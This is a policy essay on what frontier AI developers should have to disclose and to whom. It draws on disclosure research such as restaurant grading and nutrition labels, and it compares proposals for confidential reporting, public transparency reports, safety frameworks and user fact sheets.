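# What AI developers should have to disclose, and to whom

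## What a disclosure duty is for, and when disclosure works

A disclosure duty is a legal obligation to provide specified information. Food companies must print ingredients on packets, listed companies must publish accounts, and lawmakers have recently applied similar duties to frontier AI developers. These companies train models at or near the highest capability available (each law sets its own threshold). They know a great deal about their models that outsiders don't, including information relevant to catastrophic risk, which is the risk of mass casualties or very large damage that frontier AI laws focus on.

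Much of the relevant knowledge comes from evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or tends to do, for example whether it can help a novice grow a dangerous virus. The developer usually writes up the results, along with its safeguards, in a model report, which companies also call a system card or model card. STREAM, a proposed reporting standard, lists what such a write-up should contain. In a separate document, called a safety framework, the developer sets out in advance how it will assess severe risks, at what thresholds it will act, and what it will then do. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework.

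Disclosure protects people only if it changes what somebody does. A regulator may open an inquiry, a hospital may decide not to buy a model, or a developer that knows outsiders will read its results may run a test it would otherwise have skipped. Designing a disclosure duty therefore starts with identifying the recipient, the person or body to whom the developer must address the information, and the recipient's informational need, which is what the recipient must know to make a particular decision better than it could without the disclosure. A regulator deciding whether to inspect a company needs different facts from a hospital deciding whether to buy a model, so one document will rarely serve both.

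### From a fact to a changed decision

In *Full Disclosure*, Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) give the most influential account of how disclosure works. They examined eighteen American and international policies of the kind that produces corporate accounts, nutritional labels and school report cards. They call such policies targeted transparency, meaning that government compels companies or public agencies to disclose specified facts in a standard form, in order to change particular decisions by particular users. By their count, as The American Prospect reported, the US federal government alone adopted 133 such policies between 1996 and 2005. A later paper, *Targeting Transparency* (Weil, Graham and Fung), explains that governments use targeted transparency when rules, taxes or subsidies prove impractical.

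Fung and colleagues describe disclosure as a chain reaction, in which new information first enters the decisions of users and then the decisions of disclosers. *Toward Collaborative Transparency*, a later chapter of the book, calls this the "action cycle". Their example is the calorie count on American menus, which Congress required in 2010 to enlist both restaurants and diners against obesity. Diners have to notice the number, know roughly how many calories they need in a day to understand it, and care enough to order something else. Restaurants then have to notice that orders have shifted, attribute the shift to the calorie counts, and change their recipes. If they respond in some other way, such as relabelling a dish as two portions, the policy has changed their behaviour without reducing obesity.

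Disclosure can fail often even when each step in the chain usually works. If the chain has five steps and each works four times in five, independently of the others, the whole chain works about one time in three (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). These numbers are only an illustration, but they help explain why Fung and colleagues, who generally favor disclosure, found so many policies ineffective or counterproductive. The information was often incomplete, incomprehensible, or irrelevant to the people who were meant to use it.

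### Restaurant grades and surgeons' report cards

Their model of success was the hygiene grade in restaurant windows in Los Angeles County. Inspectors there had graded restaurants for some time, but in January 1998 diners began to see the grade, as a single letter, when choosing where to eat.

The early links of the chain seem to have held, with diners responding to the grades and giving restaurants a reason to improve. According to the Transparency Policy Project, which the book's authors set up at Harvard, 58 percent of the county's restaurants had an A when the programme began and 83 percent had one by 2003. The economists Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), found that inspection scores rose and demand became sensitive to hygiene. After grades were posted, revenue rose 5.7 percent at restaurants with an A and 0.7 percent at those with a B, and fell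 1 percent at those with a C.

Some of the improvement may come from changes in grading rather than cleaner kitchens. Jin and Leslie, writing in Choices, put the share of restaurants with A-level hygiene before the cards at only 25 percent, so the rise to 58 percent at the start of the programme would have been remarkably quick. *Grade inflation in restaurant hygiene inspections* (2020) examined 336,208 Los Angeles inspections from 2000 to 2010 to study what happens when the same inspector and restaurateur meet repeatedly. NBC 7 San Diego found that 99 percent of restaurants in San Diego earn an A, so diners there learn almost nothing from the grade.

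The policy, however, was meant to reduce illness. Jin and Leslie reported a 20 percent fall in hospitalizations for foodborne illness, and this was the finding that became widely known. Nearly 30 jurisdictions, from New York to South Korea, adopted grading after the study came out. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that someone cited the study in 61 percent of the enactment debates the paper identified.

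The logic of the original study is worth setting out, because the dispute turns on it. Write F for the average (logged) number of hospitalizations for foodborne illness and D for hospitalizations for other digestive disorders, which grading should not affect. CA stands for California outside Los Angeles. The effect of grading is then

[(F_LA,after − F_LA,before) − (F_CA,after − F_CA,before)] − [(D_LA,after − D_LA,before) − (D_CA,after − D_CA,before)].

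The first bracket removes statewide changes in foodborne illness, and the second removes changes that affected Los Angeles hospitals in general. The remainder is the effect of grading, provided that nothing else affected foodborne illness in Los Angeles alone at that time.

The fall in hospital admissions came from the end of a salmonella outbreak, not from restaurant grading. Jin and Leslie had hospital data for 1995 to 1999. Ho and colleagues extended the series to 1983–2009, added mandatory illness reports from 1990 onwards, and found that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had hit Southern California just before 1995. The main source appears to have been a single large egg ranch. Cases fell across the region as the outbreak ended, while northern California, which supplied much of the comparison, had never had the rise. In 1998 the salmonella rate fell by 20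 percent in Los Angeles and by 41 percent in neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade restaurants.

As a placebo test, Ho and colleagues refitted the original model as if the rest of Southern California had introduced grades in 1998. The estimated effect was a fall of 24 to 27 percent, the same range as for Los Angeles. They also found that the fitted model departed from the formula above, because it assumed that foodborne and other digestive illness followed a common trend outside Los Angeles. When they corrected this and used Southern California as the comparison, the effect disappeared.

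According to *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness* (Handan-Nader and Ho, 2019), Jin and Leslie accepted in their reply that the corrected model is more trustworthy and that the rest of Southern California looked like Los Angeles even after 1998. They explained the similarity by suggesting that grading in Los Angeles might have improved hygiene in the counties around it. Handan-Nader and Ho find this spillover implausible for a region of 55,000 square miles. Inspectors needed months to visit more than 20,000 restaurants, so any benefit should have appeared first in Los Angeles and spread slowly, but the model shows the full effect everywhere in the first quarter of 1998. Their argument seems stronger than Jin and Leslie's. A spillover that large would also undermine the original comparison between Los Angeles and its neighbours.

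Grades may still affect health. Ho and colleagues did not challenge the findings on inspection scores and demand. In a summary of the re-analysis, they also point out that better designs lack the statistical power to detect even a substantial effect, because a few outbreaks account for most hospitalizations. A later survey, reported in Food Safety Magazine, found 61 percent fewer outbreaks among agencies that grade than among those that do not, but agencies choose whether to grade, and the ones that do may differ in other ways. Detecting an effect will be far harder for frontier AI. If a county with thousands of illnesses a year cannot tell whether its disclosure policy prevents them, no government will learn whether a safety framework prevents catastrophes by counting catastrophes. It will have to look instead at whether anyone used the information and whether developers then did something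 different.

Report cards on heart surgery reached their users but failed because of how hospitals responded to them. A hospital can improve its published results by operating better, but also by avoiding patients who are likely to do badly, which hurts the sickest patients. According to Ho and colleagues, David Dranove and colleagues concluded in 2003 that this kind of selection made the cards harmful to social welfare overall. AI developers face the same temptation when they choose which evaluations to run and then publish the scores.

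### The case against mandated disclosure

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider think such failures are normal. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011), they called information disclosure a "spectacular failure". *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) summarises their central complaint as being that most people find the flood of mandated information neither comprehensible nor useful. An American taking out a federal home loan faces some 50 disclosure forms, and hardly anyone reads privacy policies. Each form may be sensible on its own, but readers don't have time for them all, and lawmakers who add more don't spend any of their own time reading them.

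The argument clearly applies to frontier AI. A model report can contain hundreds of pages of test results, and an ordinary chatbot user will not read them, let alone judge whether a virology test was hard enough. A disclosure duty that depends on that user will fail.

Shen and colleagues, a group at Stanford University, accept much of the critique but conclude that disclosure should go to intermediaries, such as journalists, academics, nonprofits and private litigants, who can analyse complicated material and turn it into something others can act on. This is a good reply, and restaurant grades support it. Diners never read an inspection report, but they can use the letter grade that a trained inspector gives after examining the kitchen.

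Relying on intermediaries also makes disclosure more demanding. An intermediary needs more detail than the public does, enough time and money to read it, and a way to act on what she finds, through a court, a newspaper, a regulator or a large customer. The restaurant inspector could also enter the kitchen, and the reader of a published document has no comparable access. An academic who has only the developer's account can notice that it is vague or contradicts itself, but she can seldom find out that it is false.

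### Where the rule and its purpose come apart

Shen and colleagues sort the failures of disclosure rules into three gaps. They write about training data, the text and images a model learns from, but the scheme applies to any disclosure duty.

The specification gap lies between what lawmakers want to achieve and the facts that they require. To expose it, Shen and colleagues went through the aims that legislators and advocates give for data transparency and asked, for each, what is the least a developer would have to disclose to serve it. Four of the pairings:

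| What somebody wants to know | Least disclosure that could answer it | Who could check the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does the training data contain personal information? | A description of the dataset and how the developer collected it | A regulator with access to the data, or one that relies on complaints |
| Was my name or likeness in the data for this model? | A yes-or-no answer to a query about that item | The person can test whether the model reveals it, but cannot confirm that it was absent |
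| Did test questions leak into the training data? | Answers to queries about those questions | Outsiders in part, from the model's behaviour on the test |
| Did the people who labelled the data receive fair pay? | An account of who they were and what they earned | Consumers cannot, at present |

A rule that requires only descriptions will serve some of these aims and not others. Nothing in the rule itself warns the reader which.

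The enforcement gap is the difference between what a rule requires and what companies do. Shen and colleagues argue that nutrition labels, which advocates of AI transparency often cite, are a poor example of effective disclosure. When the US Food and Drug Administration sampled products at random in 1994, 48 percent of them misstated their vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the agriculture department, which share responsibility for food labels, then stopped random sampling. From 1998 to 2008 the FDA obtained two court injunctions for misleading labels. Consumers have no federal right to sue, but competitors do and sometimes use it, as when the juice maker POM Wonderful sued Coca-Cola over its pomegranate claims. AI disclosure would be harder to enforce. Both food agencies have plenty of scientists, and a laboratory can measure the vitamins in juice, but few agencies have staff who understand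 AI, and no laboratory can recover a list of training data from a finished model.

The impact gap remains even when the facts are right and companies comply. Users may not understand what they read, or may have no alternative. If every good model was trained on roughly the whole internet, a buyer who objects to that practice has no other good model to choose. Companies can also follow the letter of the rule while defeating its purpose. After US law began to require labels for sesame, an allergen, more products listed it as an ingredient because companies run little risk by declaring too much, and people with the allergy had fewer foods to choose from. An AI developer could similarly warn that any model might be dangerous in any way.

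### An author looks for her book

Since January 2026, California's training-data law, AB 2013, has required developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training datasets on their websites. The summary must cover the sources of the data, the number of data points (a general range is enough), how the developer collected and cleaned the data, and whether it used synthetic data. Developers must also disclose whether the datasets include personal information or material under copyright, trademark or patent, and whether they bought or licensed the datasets.

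The bill began as consumer protection. A state assembly committee argued that Californians could not make informed purchases without knowing what data had gone into a product. As the bill moved on, its supporters hoped it would also reduce bias, deal with hallucinations, and ease privacy and copyright problems. Meanwhile, industry groups objected that it threatened trade secrets and used vague terms, and legislators weakened its requirements. They cut "a description" of the datasets down to "a high-level summary", replaced exact counts with ranges, and added exemptions. Disclosure bills are often weakened this way because the few companies that bear the costs have strong reason to lobby, while the benefits are spread over millions of people who will never hear of the bill.

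A novelist who wants to know whether a company trained its model on her book can't find out from the statements published by OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. OpenAI says it uses publicly available data, data from partners, data from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. Google's statement covers all its generative AI services at once. In it, Google acknowledges that datasets may include copyrighted material, which it uses "under applicable licenses or pursuant to law". Anthropic gives the fullest account of the three and attempts every item on the statutory list.

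The law requires companies to disclose the wrong fact, so better drafting by them would not help her much. Copyright exists from the moment somebody writes something down, so practically any large collection of text contains copyrighted work. Nearly every developer could truthfully say that its data includes copyrighted material, but that would not tell her whether it includes hers. She needs what Shen and colleagues call membership access, which no current policy mandates. She would submit the text, and the developer would tell her whether it was in the training set.

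A novelist can't work out from the model whether her novel was in its training data. A model may have been trained on the novel without ever reciting it. It may also complete a passage word for word that was not in its training data, because it can combine fragments from other texts. Even a membership query, which checks whether a work is in the training data, can be inconclusive. A search for matching strings of words will miss a paraphrase or a translation, and somebody has to look at the data to verify a "no".

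Suppose next that the developer publishes a false summary, or none at all. AB 2013 names no enforcement agency. California's attorney general would probably enforce it through the state's Unfair Competition Law, seeking up to $2,500 per violation. The novelist could also sue under that law, but she would have to show that she lost money because the developer failed to disclose, which is much harder than showing that the copying lost her money. If she won, she could get an injunction or restitution, but no penalty. Under the EU's AI Act, fines for breaching some transparency duties reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover. A developer risks a small fine if it stays silent and a copyright suit if it discloses.

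She would do better to bring the copyright suit. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a case brought by authors, a federal court allowed the plaintiffs to inspect training data. A judge could enforce this disclosure, which gave named recipients information for a specific decision and went well beyond anything on the companies' websites. But suing is slow and expensive, and if the courts hold that training on copyrighted books is fair use, what she learns will do her little good.

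The law also has opponents on the other side. xAI, the developer of Grok, sued in federal court to block it, arguing that it compels speech and the disclosure of trade secrets. xAI also argues that the statute never makes clear how consumers would use the information, so the real beneficiaries would be xAI's competitors. Shen and colleagues, who want more disclosure, think this argument echoes their own point about specification. A disclosure duty is hard to defend if the law doesn't identify who would use the information and a company can point to competitors who would.

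### What buyers do with a quality label

Unlike the evidence so far, the laboratory experiment in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) shows people choosing between AI systems. It isolates the user's end of the chain.

The experiment borrows from the economics of used cars, where buyers cannot tell a sound car from a "lemon". Erlei and colleagues recruited 330 people online and gave each of them 30 decisions about whether a skin image showed cancer, whether to approve a loan, or whether a hotel review was genuine. Each time, participants could decide for themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. A correct answer earned 30 coins. Good systems were right 90 percent of the time and lemons 15 percent. Earlier studies suggested that people deciding unaided would be right about 55 percent of the time. Three, six or nine of the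 ten systems were lemons, and nobody told the participants how many.

Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others saw an accuracy score for each system, which was true but incomplete. Every good system scored high, but so did a third of the lemons, because the score did not measure how well a system handled new cases. Another group, who faced nine lemons and one good system, saw both accuracy and the quality of the underlying data, so they could identify the good system with certainty.

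How much should a high score count for? If λ is the share of lemons, the probability that a high-scoring system is good is

(1 − λ) / [(1 − λ) + λ/3].

This comes to 7/8 with three lemons in the pool, 2/3 with six, and only 1/4 with nine, so the same true label goes from an excellent guide to a poor one as the number of lemons rises. With six lemons, the label changes the right decision. Delegating without it loses an average of 3 coins a round compared with deciding for oneself, while using it to delegate to a high scorer gains an average of 3.

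Participants used the label roughly as the theory predicts. They picked better systems when they delegated, though they did not delegate more often. Over a block of ten decisions, the label raised earnings by 36 coins with three lemons in the pool and 24 with six, or about one extra correct answer. With nine lemons the gain was 8 coins, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Without labels, participants' guesses about the number of lemons barely improved with experience, and they delegated too little when lemons were rare and too much when they were common.

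Full disclosure helped most, by 91 coins per block. Yet people who could see exactly which system was right nine times in ten still delegated only 58 percent of their decisions to AI, which cost them an average of 147 coins over the session. Erlei and colleagues suggest overconfidence, a wish to stay in control, or lingering distrust as possible reasons, but did not test which of them applied. They advise regulators to prefer a few enforceable, interpretable facts to exhaustive technical reporting.

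That advice is reasonable for customers choosing a product, but it shouldn't be applied directly to catastrophic risk. In the experiment, the labels were guaranteed to be true, sellers couldn't pick a flattering test, and prices stayed fixed. The participants also bore the results of their own choices, whereas the victims of a catastrophe would mostly be people who never chose the model. A buyer has little reason to pay for their safety, however clear the label. For that kind of risk, the recipient who matters most is more likely to be a regulator or an outside expert, who may need the technical detail that would overwhelm a customer.

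### Questions for a duty on frontier developers

Before a disclosure duty becomes law, its drafters can ask which decision the information should change. The answer has to be a specific decision, such as whether the state opens an investigation, and not a general aim like public awareness. Drafters can then ask who makes that decision, whether that recipient has the staff and legal power to act, and which facts would change the outcome. They can also ask in what form and by when the facts must arrive, since a test result published after a model's release cannot affect the decision to release it. Finally, they can ask who will check that the facts are true, and what access the checker will have to the developer's evidence.

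## Four proposals for who should be told what

Once lawmakers know which decision a disclosure should inform, they still have to choose who receives it. The main published proposals differ most on that choice. They range from confidential reports for officials and selected specialists to a short fact sheet for anyone who uses a chatbot.

### Confidential reports for governments, rivals and experts

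Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) proposed a mostly confidential system in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*. Some of them worked at Google DeepMind, so the design may partly reflect what a developer could accept. Their system sorts a developer's knowledge into three categories and assigns recipients to each.

| Category | What it contains | Government | Other developers | Independent experts |
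|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development and deployment | Model architecture, training data, computing power, current and planned training runs, present and expected uses | Yes | No | No |
| Risks and harms | Results of safety tests, incidents and near misses, evidence of dangerous capabilities | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mitigations | Safeguards against misuse, monitoring, security standards, screening of staff and customers, and cases where these failed | Yes | Yes | Yes |

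The split between the first row and the others depends more on commercial value than on danger. A competitor could copy a training method, so only officials see it. Evidence that a model can help someone alter a pathogen would do far more harm in the wrong hands, but three kinds of recipient get it because each can use it. Another developer can test its own model for the same ability, a virologist can judge how alarming the result is, and an official can commission further tests. To contain the danger, Kolt and colleagues expect recipients to have strong information security, and they would let a developer share the most hazardous findings only with some government bodies.

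They also set out what a government body needs to make good use of such reports. It must be able to keep them secure, and it needs the technical competence to understand them, the resources and legal authority to respond, and enough independence to respond impartially. Few agencies have all of these. The American candidates in 2024 included the AI Safety Institute, part of the standards agency NIST, and the Federal Trade Commission. NIST had technical staff but doesn't regulate companies. The FTC can take a company to court, but its usual work is policing markets rather than evaluating virology tests.

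Kolt and colleagues admit that governments will need time and talent to build this capacity. They suggest sending cybersecurity findings to a cybersecurity agency and biological ones to a biosecurity agency. Each agency would be better able to understand what it received, but nobody might have a view of the whole model. Independent experts would fill some of the gap by receiving reports themselves and advising officials on what to ask for, though they couldn't make officials act on a worrying test result. Kolt and colleagues want experts who know a field that government knows poorly and who habitually look for ways a system could fail or be abused.

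### Facts that fit two categories

Kolt and colleagues concede that their categories overlap. A new alignment technique, a method for making a model behave as its developer intends, both improves the product and reduces risk. They give sample lists for cybersecurity and biosecurity rather than a precise rule for such cases.

Those lists show how hard the sorting would be. In the biosecurity list, evaluations of a model's skill at designing experiments or following laboratory procedures go only to government, while evaluations of whether it can explain how to make a pandemic pathogen go to government, rivals and experts. A test of whether a model can find the mistake in a failed attempt to grow a virus fits both categories. Training data raises the same problem. Only officials would see the full list of biology papers, but rivals would learn which dangerous papers the developer left out, and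 from that they could infer something about what it kept.

In practice the developer would sort the facts, and it would have a reason to label a borderline fact "development" because fewer people would then see it. It would be better to decide which details of a fact each audience receives than to put the whole fact in one category. Kolt and colleagues already propose this for incidents. Under their proposal, a report to other developers would describe the hazardous use but omit the model's architecture, training methods, computing power and data. For the failed virus experiment, the developer could tell rivals and experts the task and the success rate, and give officials those details plus an account of how it trained the model.

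### What to report before training starts

Kolt and colleagues do not settle when a developer should report. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, considers the earliest useful moment, before a large training run begins. He works from the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies made at a summit in Seoul in 2024. The companies promised to publish how they carry out their safety commitments, except where publication would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. In those cases they should still give the details to trusted actors such as their home governments.

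Belfield applies this test to expected compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer plans to use in training. Governments often use compute as a rough guide to which models need scrutiny, so they want to know whether a run will cross a legal threshold. Outsiders could use the figure to estimate the model's abilities and energy use, but competitors could also use it to estimate the model's performance and cost. Belfield thinks publication would bring substantial benefits but does not decide whether they outweigh the commercial harm. Publishing a range might settle much of the dispute. The public could learn that a run will exceed 10^26 operations, which is enough to show that a threshold applies, while the government receives the exact number.

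A range protects less than it seems to, however, because the items on Belfield's list are related:

training compute = the cluster's peak speed × the share of that speed achieved × training time.

A cluster with a peak speed of 10^20 operations per second, running at an assumed 40 percent of that speed, reaches 10^26 operations in about 29 days. An official who knows the dates of a run and the size of the cluster can therefore check the compute figure a developer reports. Belfield values this kind of cross-check and would extend it to dataset size and expected capability. But a competitor can do the same calculation, so keeping compute confidential achieves little if the developer publishes its training dates and satellite images show the size of its power supply. The decision about what to publish therefore has to cover all of these facts together.

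Belfield's answer on cybersecurity is clearer. A detailed public account of a company's defences would help attackers, so he would have the company publish only enough to affirm that its security is sufficient to meet its commitments. It would also give the government details of its physical, personnel and computer security, along with its level on a five-step scale from the research organisation RAND. Officials could use this to judge whether the company can resist a hostile state and where it needs help. The public statement is much less useful because readers can't check whether the security is sufficient, though they may be able to hold the company to that claim after a theft.

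Belfield doesn't expect any of this to cost much, because companies already have the information and documenting it would cost a small fraction of what a frontier training run does. That seems right for compute and dates, but forecasts of a model's capabilities may cost more, because a company may have only a rough internal guess and would want lawyers to review it before sending it to a government.

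### The federal rule that remained a proposal

In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 legally required some disclosure to the government. Developers had to report on their training activities, who held the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model), and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. At first the requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on genetic sequences. Kolt and colleagues noted that the order did not specify what the reports had to contain.

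The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security tried to fill in the details. In *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), it proposed that companies report on development, cybersecurity and red-teaming. The reports would be quarterly and include plans for the next six months, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024). Owners of very large computing clusters would also have to report, starting at 10^20 operations per second, the speed used in the example above.

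Developers would also have had to answer the bureau's questions, according to the law firm Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*. This power is valuable to an agency that is still learning the subject, because a form collects only what its author thought of in advance. With it, officials can follow up on an odd answer, if they know enough to notice that it is odd.

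President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, while the bureau's rule was still a proposal. Developers had little reason to build a permanent reporting system around an order that the next president could cancel. State legislatures have since passed laws that partly serve the same purpose.

### What developers tell each other

Under the system that Kolt and colleagues propose, a developer receives reports from others only if it contributes its own. They intend this reciprocity rule to reward participation and prevent free-riding. Its incentive is weak at the start. Suppose n developers already take part, the reports of each are worth v to a newcomer, and contributing costs the newcomer c in legal risk, lost reputation and staff time. On these terms it gains by joining only if

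n × v > c.

If contributing costs a developer three times what one other member's reports are worth to it, the developer gains by joining only once at least four others have. Kolt and colleagues therefore suggest that developers commit collectively in advance. Each would pay a deposit and get it back in instalments as long as it participated in good faith. Even then, a developer with an excellent testing team would give more than it received, and the others might need its reports most.

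Reciprocity can also reduce safety. If members discovered a prompt that removes the safeguards from most current models, a small laboratory outside the system, perhaps too short of staff to contribute, would not hear about it, and its model would remain open to misuse. Excluding outsiders is reasonable for general know-how, but an urgent warning should go to every developer with a vulnerable model.

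Competition law complicates this exchange. Belfield points out that release dates and cost structures can count as commercially sensitive. A developer can generally publish them or give them to a government without raising antitrust concerns, but telling a few competitors privately may raise them. Kolt and colleagues avoid much of the problem by keeping development details away from rivals. Even so, rivals that receive final safety results in May could guess that the launch is in June. Belfield's remedies for security information, which are to share only what is necessary or to send it through a third party or a government process, would help here too. An intermediary could hold back non-urgent results until after the launch. It could also remove the developer's name, as Kolt and colleagues suggest for damaging reports, although there are so few frontier developers that a distinctive test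 may still identify the one that ran it.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, lets developers share safety information voluntarily. It is the closest existing counterpart to the exchange between developers that Kolt and colleagues proposed, but it covers only part of their design. Officials and independent experts have no general right to see what members tell each other, so they can't easily judge whether a member is holding back its most serious findings.

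### One public report for every reader

Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) take the opposite approach in *Foundation Model Transparency Reports*. They propose that developers publish regular reports on their foundation models, the large general models on which other companies build products. They took the idea from social media. Google published its first figures on government requests for user data and content removal in 2010, and by 2021, 88 technology companies had published similar reports.

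Those reports usually gathered information in one place under predictable headings, and the better ones explained it to outsiders. But the platforms chose what to count and how, so they could leave out unflattering facts, and nobody could compare one company with another. Bommasani and colleagues add three requirements: somebody other than the company chooses the contents, every company reports the same items, and each explains how it calculated its figures. The need for an explanation was already clear in AI, because Google had compared its Gemini model with GPT-4 on a standard knowledge test using scores that came from different prompting methods.

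Standard public reports can be useful. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, X had to report how many content moderators it had for each language. It had more than 2,000 whose primary language was English and at most two each for Bulgarian, Croatian, Dutch and several others. A Dutch journalist or regulator could act on the Dutch figure without special training.

Bommasani and colleagues propose that AI developers publish reports covering 100 standard items, ranging from training data to safety tests to how people use the model. Of these, 57 appeared in none of the six government policies they examined. Executive Order 14110 covered only five, and it was the only one of the six that required companies to report to government alone. A developer that wanted to withhold an item would still have to list it and, where possible, give a reason, so readers could see what was missing. Because every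 answer goes to the same readers, nobody has to decide whether a fact counts as a capability or a safeguard. But a finding that would help a terrorist can't go in a public report, and the proposal has no confidential version.

Standard items would help an agency with few technical staff, since an official could compare several reports and see what each left out. The official would still struggle to tell whether a disclosed test was any good. Publishing also avoids the competition problem of private exchange, though rivals can read everything. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that reporting can be expensive and do not include that expense in their design. They expect one standard report to save money for companies that face overlapping rules in several jurisdictions.

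### Scores without readers

The same research effort has produced an annual measure of how much companies disclose. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), gives thirteen companies an average score of 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The five members of the Frontier Model Forum in the sample finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but have little incentive to be highly transparent.

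The average was 58 the year before, but that comparison exaggerates the decline. Four companies entered the Index for the first time with scores of 14, 14, 26 and 32, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Without them, the 2025 average would be about 49. The team also changed the indicators and made several harder to satisfy, which may explain some of the remaining fall. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74 percent in 2024 to 30 percent in 2025, and that drop is harder to explain away.

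A high score doesn't show that anyone has learned something important. Each indicator is worth one point, so a company gains as much for disclosing the water used in training as for disclosing the level of risk at which it would act. An official concerned with catastrophic risk would have to set aside the total score and read the few relevant answers.

The research group EleutherAI made a broader version of this objection to the Index's first edition, from 2023. Those who wrote it were not neutral, since they had ties to BLOOM-Z, an open model they thought the Index had marked unfairly. They argued that transparency is a means to other ends, such as accountability, and that the Index mostly measured it without regard to those ends. Companies trying to raise their scores can produce documents that satisfy the checklist but help nobody. OpenAI's GPT-4 had scored 48 although, in EleutherAI's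 view, the company had disclosed nothing substantial about how it built the model. EleutherAI also expected the Index to favour large companies, which can hire people to write the documents.

The prediction about large companies has held up poorly. In 2025, Writer and AI21 Labs, two much smaller companies, scored well above Google, Amazon and OpenAI. The point about purpose is more persuasive. Wan and colleagues can show that companies respond to the Index, since companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each in 2024. But targeted transparency also needs users to respond, and counting disclosures doesn't show whether they do. Lawmakers are the clearest users so far. Wan and colleagues report that the first Index fed into the transparency requirements of the EU's AI Act, which is evidence that the list of questions was useful, but not that anyone has acted on the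 companies' answers.

### A developer's plan for developers

In July 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, proposed a much narrower duty of public disclosure in *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025). It would apply only to the largest companies, with possible cut-offs of about $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in annual spending on research or capital. It would cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and serious harm from models that act on their own against the intentions of their developers and users.

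Anthropic's two-page outline, *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework*, would require a company to write and follow a safety framework, called a Secure Development Framework, before releasing a model. The safety framework would name the models covered, explain how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, identify a responsible executive, and describe how employees can raise concerns. The company would publish this document and certify that it was complying with it. It would also publish a system card with each release.

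Anthropic expects researchers, governments and the public to read these documents, and policymakers to use them in deciding whether they need stricter rules. This is a reasonable use for public information, because legislators can't easily rely on evidence they are forbidden to discuss, and they can compare published frameworks to see what the more careful companies already do. Anthropic also had an interest in the result. It already published such a framework, so the law would have cost it less than it would have cost a competitor that didn't, and Anthropic presented the proposal partly as a way to stop companies from withdrawing these documents later.

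Under the proposal, an attorney general could seek civil penalties for material violations. This suits an office without AI specialists, because a lawyer can compare what a company promised with what it did without knowing how to judge a virology test. Employees would do much of the checking. The proposal makes it illegal for a company to lie about its compliance, so an employee who knows of a lie can report a clear violation of law and claim existing whistleblower protections. But the design also rewards vagueness, because a promise to "consider appropriate safeguards" is much harder to break than a commitment to run a specific test before release. Anthropic would also give companies 30 days to correct a violation, and its outline doesn't limit this to minor or accidental ones.

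The largest gap in Anthropic's plan is its treatment of secrets. A company could remove trade secrets, confidential business information and anything that would materially compromise public safety or the model's security, as long as it briefly identified and justified each omission. The company would therefore decide for itself whether anyone else sees a safety finding that is also a commercial secret, and no outsider could check its justification against the missing text. The commitments that Belfield examines address this by giving a trusted government body whatever the public can't see. Anthropic's plan only requires a company to keep copies of its frameworks for five years, so an attorney general might obtain a full version, but only once she had grounds to investigate.

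The central part of the proposal now has a counterpart in California's SB 53.

### A label for users, and the burden on start-ups

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) wants developers to disclose much less. Perault's *AI Model Facts* describes a short fact sheet for people choosing an AI product. It could list the model's release date, training data cutoff and supported languages, the company's headquarters location, links to its terms of service, and perhaps the model's scores on well-established benchmarks. Only developers of base models would have to publish one, so a start-up that adapts someone else's model would not.

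This label has a clear audience and some practical value. If a model's data ends in April, a user shouldn't rely on it for the result of a basketball final in June. Few of the facts could fit two categories, they raise no obvious antitrust problem, and an agency could check most of them in an afternoon. But an official would learn almost nothing from the label about whether a model could help someone make a weapon, or whether its developer had checked. Benchmark scores come closest to informing users about quality, subject to the limits Erlei and colleagues found for incomplete scores.

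Perault's main argument is that disclosure laws cost start-ups a larger share of their revenue than they cost large companies. When a law punishes inaccurate disclosure, a company has to collect the facts, check them and pay lawyers to review them, and much of that expense is the same whatever the company's size. If it came to $500,000 a year, a company with revenue of $100 million would spend 0.5 percent of its revenue on compliance, while a start-up with revenue of $2 million would spend 25 percent. Different rules in fifty states would make this worse, and the start-up would have less money to spend on the product it needs to compete with larger companies. Perault works for an investor in start-ups, but that doesn't affect the calculation.

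It is an argument for exempting small companies, though, which Anthropic's proposal does. The argument is stronger against a duty that applies to every developer. It also applies to the exchange that Kolt and colleagues propose, where a small laboratory would have to contribute reports before it could receive any. But it gives little reason to excuse a company that spends $1 billion a year on research from writing down how it tests for biological risks.

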